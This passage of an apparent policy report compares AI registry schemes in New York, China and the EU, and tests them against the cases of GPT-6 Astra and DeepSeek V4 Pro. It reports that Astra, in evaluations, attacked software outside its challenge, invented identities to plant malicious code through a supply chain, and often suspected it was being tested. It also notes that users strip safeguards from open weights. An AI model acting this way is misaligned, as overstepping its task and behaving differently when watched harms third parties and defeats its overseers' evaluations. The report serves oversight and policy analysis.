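New York hopes to get much of its technical expertise from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched on 10 November at Binghamton University. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the centre will bring together more than 80 scientists from institutions across the state to test advanced AI systems on the Empire AI consortium's computers. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are its interim directors. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital and will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

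The centre's plans fit a dangerous-capability registry well. Its researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them. In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, Morrisett also mentions using formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to keep agents from escaping their sandboxes. That research could help DIGIT's staff work out what to ask after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

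The centre's weak point is its access to models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not change this for unreleased models. Its researchers could test a public chatbot thoroughly and never see the internal model that worries the developer more.

DIGIT may not be able to show the filings to the centre's researchers. The New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". A state university might qualify, but Columbia is private. The act also requires DIGIT to restrict internal-use reports to personnel who are authorised to know their contents. The simplest solution is to appoint a few of the centre's researchers to DIGIT part-time, with the same duty of confidentiality as its permanent staff and a ban on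 financial ties to developers.

McKernon and colleagues want the government to run a registry with as little outside help as possible. They point to the credit-rating agencies, whose assessments contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and to Boeing, where investigators blamed shortcomings in how the company certified its own aircraft. They also argue that officials who do the work themselves learn from it and can apply those lessons when they write new rules.

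The conflict of interest in those two examples is less of a concern with university researchers, who are not checking their own products, but the argument about learning still fully applies. If DIGIT sends every difficult filing to Binghamton and gets back a one-page opinion, its staff will still need metaphors to understand filings in five years. Part-time appointments would help here too, because the researchers and officials would read the filings together.

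A national registry would use scarce specialists better than separate state registries. California, New York and Illinois will each need people who understand the same few companies, and a developer could have to explain one model to three offices. McKernon and colleagues favour a national registry mainly because a state or city would find its own hard to enforce, but the shortage of experts is an equally good reason.

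### What outsiders can check

China's public list of generative AI services includes only those whose filings succeeded, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies are waiting, how long they have waited, or whether some succeed more easily than others. Sheehan and Du add that the short public entries for algorithms do not encourage citizens to judge the algorithms' biases for themselves.

New York will publish a list, without contact details, of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system could check that its developer has filed, but not whether the state knows about the particular model. A missing name would be ambiguous, as in China. The company might have too little revenue to have to file, do nothing with frontier models in New York, or be breaking the law.

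McKernon and colleagues propose a public database of registered models, but at first they would let only approved officials see everything else in the registry. They argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny, fewer legal complications and less resistance from developers.

Less scrutiny would make the officials' work easier, but this is a doubtful advantage because outsiders need to check that work. If the registry were confidential, they would not know whether DIGIT took a year to read a summary or never asked a developer a question. Publication also lets people who know the developers' products scrutinize the filings. If a company advertises extensive security testing but states in its public entry that it has not tested a model for cyberattacks, a journalist can notice the contradiction without help from the state.

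Publishing the information without names is a poor compromise when there are so few companies. From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. With a dozen developers, one of which has been in the news for a break-in, readers will guess whose incident it was and may wrongly blame a competitor. DIGIT would do better to ask permission to name the developer when the incident is already public, and to give only broad totals for other incidents.

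### What should stay confidential

Some of the information, such as a model's size, training compute and algorithm design, is commercially valuable, which is a good reason not to publish everything. Other registries publish only part of such material. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration publishes basic facts about approved drugs but protects proprietary details such as clinical trial data. The EU's chemicals register publishes how a substance is classified and labelled, but not its full composition or how the company makes it.

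Trade secrets lose value with age. A competitor would pay well to know the training compute of a model that comes out next month, but very little for the same figure for a model from three years ago. A registry could therefore publish such figures automatically after, say, two years, unless the developer shows that they are still sensitive.

Other information stays dangerous for longer. McKernon and colleagues warn that criminals could use the results of capability tests and risk assessments to learn how to misuse a model or get around its safeguards. They compare these results to the International Atomic Energy Agency's records of nuclear material, which the agency mostly restricts to its authorised staff and member states because thieves could use them.

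The danger of disclosure depends on the level of detail. The published British result for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 successes in 10 attempts, is important for the public to know and contains no instructions for an attacker, though a transcript of a successful attempt might. Biology requires more caution because even the name of a task on which a model did well could point someone to a promising method.

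The registry would also attract thieves. Each developer already holds its own security plans and test results, but a registry would put those of a dozen companies in one place. In 2015, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of more than 20 million people. McKernon and colleagues suggest following the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. That is sensible, but the surest protection is for the office not to hold documents it doesn't need.

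New York's confidentiality rules have two gaps. The exemption from the state's public records law covers incident reports and internal-use reports, but not the disclosure statement. That hardly matters while the statement contains only facts about the company. If DIGIT added questions about dangerous capabilities, anyone could request the answers, and the office would have to rely on general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold them. The second gap is probably a drafting error. The exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the error, but the legislature should fix both gaps before DIGIT expands the form.

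### Four levels of access

A registry can meet most of these concerns if it gives different readers access to different parts of an entry.

| Readers | What they can see | How this limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Developer, model and version, date of registration, whether the weights are downloadable, and the dangerous capabilities for which the developer has tested | Contains no scores, methods or designs |
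| Outside researchers whom the office has approved | Training compute, test methods and overall scores | Confidentiality agreements and no financial ties to developers protect trade secrets |
| The office's own specialists | Results for each task, successful ways around the safeguards, and the sites and dates of training runs | Few people see hazardous details, and the system records each time they do |
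| Two or three named officials | Detailed security plans and the names of people who can reach the weights | They read these at the developer's premises, so a thief cannot steal them from the office |

The public level should include released models only. A public entry for an internal model would reveal the developer's plans to competitors and be of no use to customers. For internal models, the office could publish a total across all developers.

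The fourth level needs a safeguard, because a developer could quietly rewrite a document that stays in its own building. A hash prevents this. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. The developer finishes its security plan, calculates the hash and files only the hash with the office.
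2. When officials visit, they open the plan and calculate the hash again.
3. If the two strings match, they are reading the same document that existed on the filing date.

The match proves that nobody has altered the document, but its contents could still be false. The developer could also lose the file, so the law should treat a missing document as a failure to file. New York could extend its five-year retention rule for unredacted documents to those that officials read on site. The office should keep its own record of anything officials might need in an emergency, such as whom to call and how to shut a model down.

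The office should also publish how many filings it received, how long it took to read them, how often it asked for corrections, and how many companies it found not to be covered. These figures contain no information about any model. They would provide information missing from China's list of successful filings and let legislators see whether the office has enough specialists.

DIGIT needs agreements with other governments before it has a report to share, because there may be no time to arrange them during an attack. When DIGIT sends a report to another agency, the act exempts that report from New York's public records law. But a California agency answers records requests under California law, and a federal agency under federal law, so DIGIT should find out whether the recipient can keep a report confidential before sending it.

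## Applying the schemes to two real models

Even an office with expert readers and secure storage learns only what developers file. Governments have tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so we can compare what the testers found with what a filing would have contained. Much of this comparison is hypothetical, because New York's act was not in force in 2026 and China's rules would have covered Astra only if someone had offered it to the public in mainland China.

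### GPT-6 Astra from August to December 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to work with government agencies on testing it.

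On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from 2024.

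A test on a real browser is more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the browser's source code and a goal, but no ideas for how to reach it. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, was less sure that Astra could attack such targets. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An official with both results could reasonably doubt that Astra met OpenAI's definition, and a form with a single yes-or-no box would not have shown the disagreement.

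Release began on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier that the strongest cyber functions would not be open to everyone. The system card came out the same day as the model and contained the first results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI had given Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked software outside the challenge. It invented identities, made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to win the developers' trust, and tried to get malicious code accepted. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out using the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked software outside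 the challenge in only 2 of 500 runs.

AISI published its own report on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main result, which is that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The system card's 60 out of 499 is only 12%, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting. The change of instructions made an even larger difference, cutting the rate by a factor of 30. An official would therefore learn very little from a percentage without knowing what instructions the model was given.

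OpenAI's own test had suggested the opposite. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of trespass and still commit another. But a developer that filed only its own result would have left officials with the wrong impression, even though the result was accurate.

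A problem with all these tests is that Astra often suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, found that the model expressed this suspicion in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence either way. AISI likewise could not tell how much the model's suspicion had affected its attacks.

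AISI published its latest test on 1 December. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's testers spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12.

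The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended because a setup error let the models start with access to internal systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that some Windows protections were off. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra cost only $429. AISI had tested the model before its release, but this result came out 89 days after the release.

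### What each filing would have told a government

For the Chinese filings, the table assumes that a company offered Astra to the public in mainland China on OpenAI's dates. For New York, it assumes that the RAISE Act was already in force and that Astra's training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The system card gives no compute figure, a gap that a registry could fill. The EU's duties were already in force, and the table assumes that they covered Astra, but notices to the European Commission are not public.

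| Event in 2026 | China's algorithm filing | China's generative AI filing | New York's disclosure statement | New York's other reports | EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | Nothing | Test accounts for an unfinished version | Company details | Nothing | Notice that the model exceeds the compute threshold |
| 1 September: OpenAI declares the level reached | Nothing | Results of content tests | No change | Nothing | Any evaluations the Commission had obtained (unpublished) |
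| 3 September: release begins | Due by 17 September | Completed filing | No change | Transparency report | Evaluation and risk assessment (contents unpublished) |
| 28 September: AISI reports its tests | Self-assessment (contents unpublished) | No new filing | No change | Nothing until the summary due on 30 October | Possible grounds for the Commission to investigate |

China's generative AI filing would have given officials the closest look at the model before its release. The filing takes two months on average in Beijing, so a company planning to launch on 3 September would have had to apply in early July. But Astra was still in training at the time of the July attack, after which OpenAI paused some of that training. Officials would therefore have tested a version that users never received.

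They would also have looked mainly for forbidden answers, and Astra was an improvement by that measure. It refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests written to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was much better at hacking. The cyber version for selected testers might not have needed a filing, since the public could not use it.

How a tester counts refusals can decide the result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's warning level is 80%. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right. OpenAI published both figures and judged Astra by the higher one. If a form required only "the score", a less careful developer could report the lower one and stay below the warning level.

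New York's disclosure statement would have been the same on all four dates, because the fields in the New York State Senate's text describe only the company. It would still have given officials three people to contact about OpenAI's announcement on 7 August.

The transparency report would have been much more useful. OpenAI's real system card would probably have met most of New York's requirements, and it contained the first AISI results. But DIGIT would have received it only on the day of release, along with everyone else. The quarterly summary of internal-use risks would have followed on 30 October, under the deadline the National Law Review gives, 84 days after OpenAI's first warning. AISI's simulated attacks would not have triggered an incident report because they harmed nobody.

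A system card can also change after publication. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its alignment results that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. An office that had saved only the 3 September copy would have missed this. OpenAI dates such changes in a log at the top of the document, and a registry should require the same.

The Commission might have known about Astra before anyone else outside OpenAI, perhaps months before August, because the notice it receives depends on compute. It would have known that a large model was coming but had no reason to single it out. After the announcement of 7 August, it could have asked for documents or begun its own evaluation, but it would have been acting on what OpenAI had published on its website.

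In this case, none of the required filings would have revealed the cyber capability as early as OpenAI's voluntary post did. Defenders of registries can fairly reply that the law has to deal with developers who would not have written that post. Such a developer could have said nothing until 3 September under New York's rules, and under China's it might not have had to disclose the capability even then. A filing due at the first evaluation for dangerous capabilities would have closed most of this gap, because officials would have had a file on Astra by early August whether or not the company wanted publicity.

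### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the open weights

DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the public in China, so the rules require both filings. The public entries do not include the attachments that Bit Wise lists, so someone who read only the entries would learn little more than that officials had accepted a DeepSeek service. They would not learn whether V4 Pro can break into a computer network, or that anyone can download its weights.

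Foreign governments could find out more because the weights are open. In April 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran V4 Pro on rented cloud chips and tested it on nine benchmarks. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
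|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| CAISI's unpublished programming test | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI also combined the benchmarks into one score, on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro's 32% on hacking is less certain than it appears in the table, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges. CAISI also gave each model a fairly small budget, so a patient attacker might get more out of V4 Pro.

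On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so DeepSeek had not invented its figures. The gap came from the choice of benchmarks, and CAISI had committed to its list before seeing any results.

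Here the developer's evidence made the model look stronger than it was, which is a harmless error for a safety official. A company wants high scores when it advertises a product, but it would want low ones on a form about cyberattacks, where a high score may bring inspections, and it could choose its tests accordingly. Officials should compare the form with the company's advertising.

AISI specifically examined open models' cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten, and names V4-Pro among those that matched older closed systems. CAISI's eight-month estimate doesn't conflict with this, because cyber is only one of the five fields it covers. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps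 of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

As BadLlama showed, users can remove an open model's safeguards. A Chinese official might be satisfied that DeepSeek's chatbot refuses a request for malware, while someone abroad runs the same weights with the refusals removed. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US agency NIST about earlier DeepSeek models, lists censorship, which is one result of the Chinese process, among the possible risks to users and national security.

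Open weights make some of a registry's work easier. CAISI needed no test account or permission, and it could verify which version it was testing by hashing the downloaded file. AISI has to trust OpenAI about which version of Astra it is testing. But CAISI's tests came after publication, when no government could recall the model. A filing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, but the American and British governments have little power to demand such a filing from a company in Hangzhou.

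New York's act might not apply to DeepSeek at all. The base model of R1, DeepSeek's best-known earlier system, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. V4 Pro would have needed about 30 times that much compute to count as a frontier model in New York, and about three times that much to require a notice in the EU. Even if a model exceeded New York's threshold, the state would have to show that DeepSeek developed, deployed or operated it there, which is hard when New Yorkers can run the weights on their own machines. The revenue test would matter only for registration and the other duties of large developers.

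### Both models against the five questions

The Chinese and New York columns are hypothetical for Astra, and the New York columns are hypothetical for DeepSeek too. "Unpublished" marks answers that only the authorities can see.

| Question | China's two filings | New York's disclosure statement | New York's other reports | EU duties, above the threshold | Government tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
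| Who is developing the model? | Provider's name | Astra: names, owners and contacts. DeepSeek: probably nothing | Astra: developer's name. DeepSeek: probably nothing | Provider's name (unpublished) | Not tested |
| How large is it? | Sources of training data (unpublished); no known question on compute | Nothing | No compute figure required | Compute above the threshold, number of parameters (unpublished) | DeepSeek: testers can count the parameters. Astra: nothing |
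| What can it do? | General description; content tests (unpublished) | Nothing | Astra: summary of risk assessments at release | Evaluations (unpublished) | Astra: solved Zero Energy. DeepSeek: 32% on difficult hacking challenges |
| How does the developer safeguard it? | Self-assessment and blocked keywords (unpublished) | Nothing | Astra: published safety framework | Risk mitigation (unpublished) | AISI tested Astra's abilities with its cyber safeguards off. DeepSeek: users can remove safeguards |
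| What has changed since the filing? | Update to the algorithm filing within 10 working days | Changes to the company only | Astra: new report for a substantially modified version | Notice for each further model | Known only when testers return, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra |

The column for New York's disclosure statement is the most certain, because the statute lists the fields and there are no reports that DIGIT has added any about models. The Chinese and EU columns depend heavily on documents that outsiders cannot read. DeepSeek's self-assessment could contain a thorough cyber evaluation, and the CAC could know more about V4 Pro than CAISI does. The published testing standard gives no reason to expect this, but it doesn't rule it out. If such an evaluation became known, China's entry for "What can it do?" would change from the weakest in the table to one of the strongest.

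The same uncertainty applies to the Commission, which may hold detailed evaluations of Astra. Any ranking of the schemes based on the table would therefore reflect only what each one requires developers to write down and what the public can check.

### Whether two famous models are a fair test

Astra and V4 Pro may make registries look less useful than they are. OpenAI publicised its finding, AISI had access before release, and CAISI could download DeepSeek's weights, so a filing would have added little. A model from an obscure company would attract fewer testers and reporters, and New York's list of owners and contacts might then be the most useful record the state had.

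Comparing two well-known models also makes registries look more effective than they are. Both companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so it is natural to assume that they would file. The hardest case for any registry is a developer that trains a frontier model and never registers, and a comparison of two well-known products cannot include it. Both cases also involve hacking, where a practice network gives a clear result. Biological risks are harder to test safely, so government tests might have less of an advantage there.

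These objections affect the first question most, because officials already knew who was behind Astra and V4 Pro. They hardly affect the question of what a model can do, because New York's disclosure statement has no field for capabilities, no matter how obscure the developer is, and China's published tests reward refusals from any model.

A fairer comparison would start from a random sample, and a registry is a good source for one. The CAC could pick 60 of the 1,245 services on its list, test the underlying models for dangerous capabilities with refusals turned off, and compare the results with the filings. If it found no dangerous capabilities in those 60, up to about 5% of the list, or some 62 services, could still rely on a dangerous model. New York will have so few registrants that it could skip sampling and ask to test one model from each.
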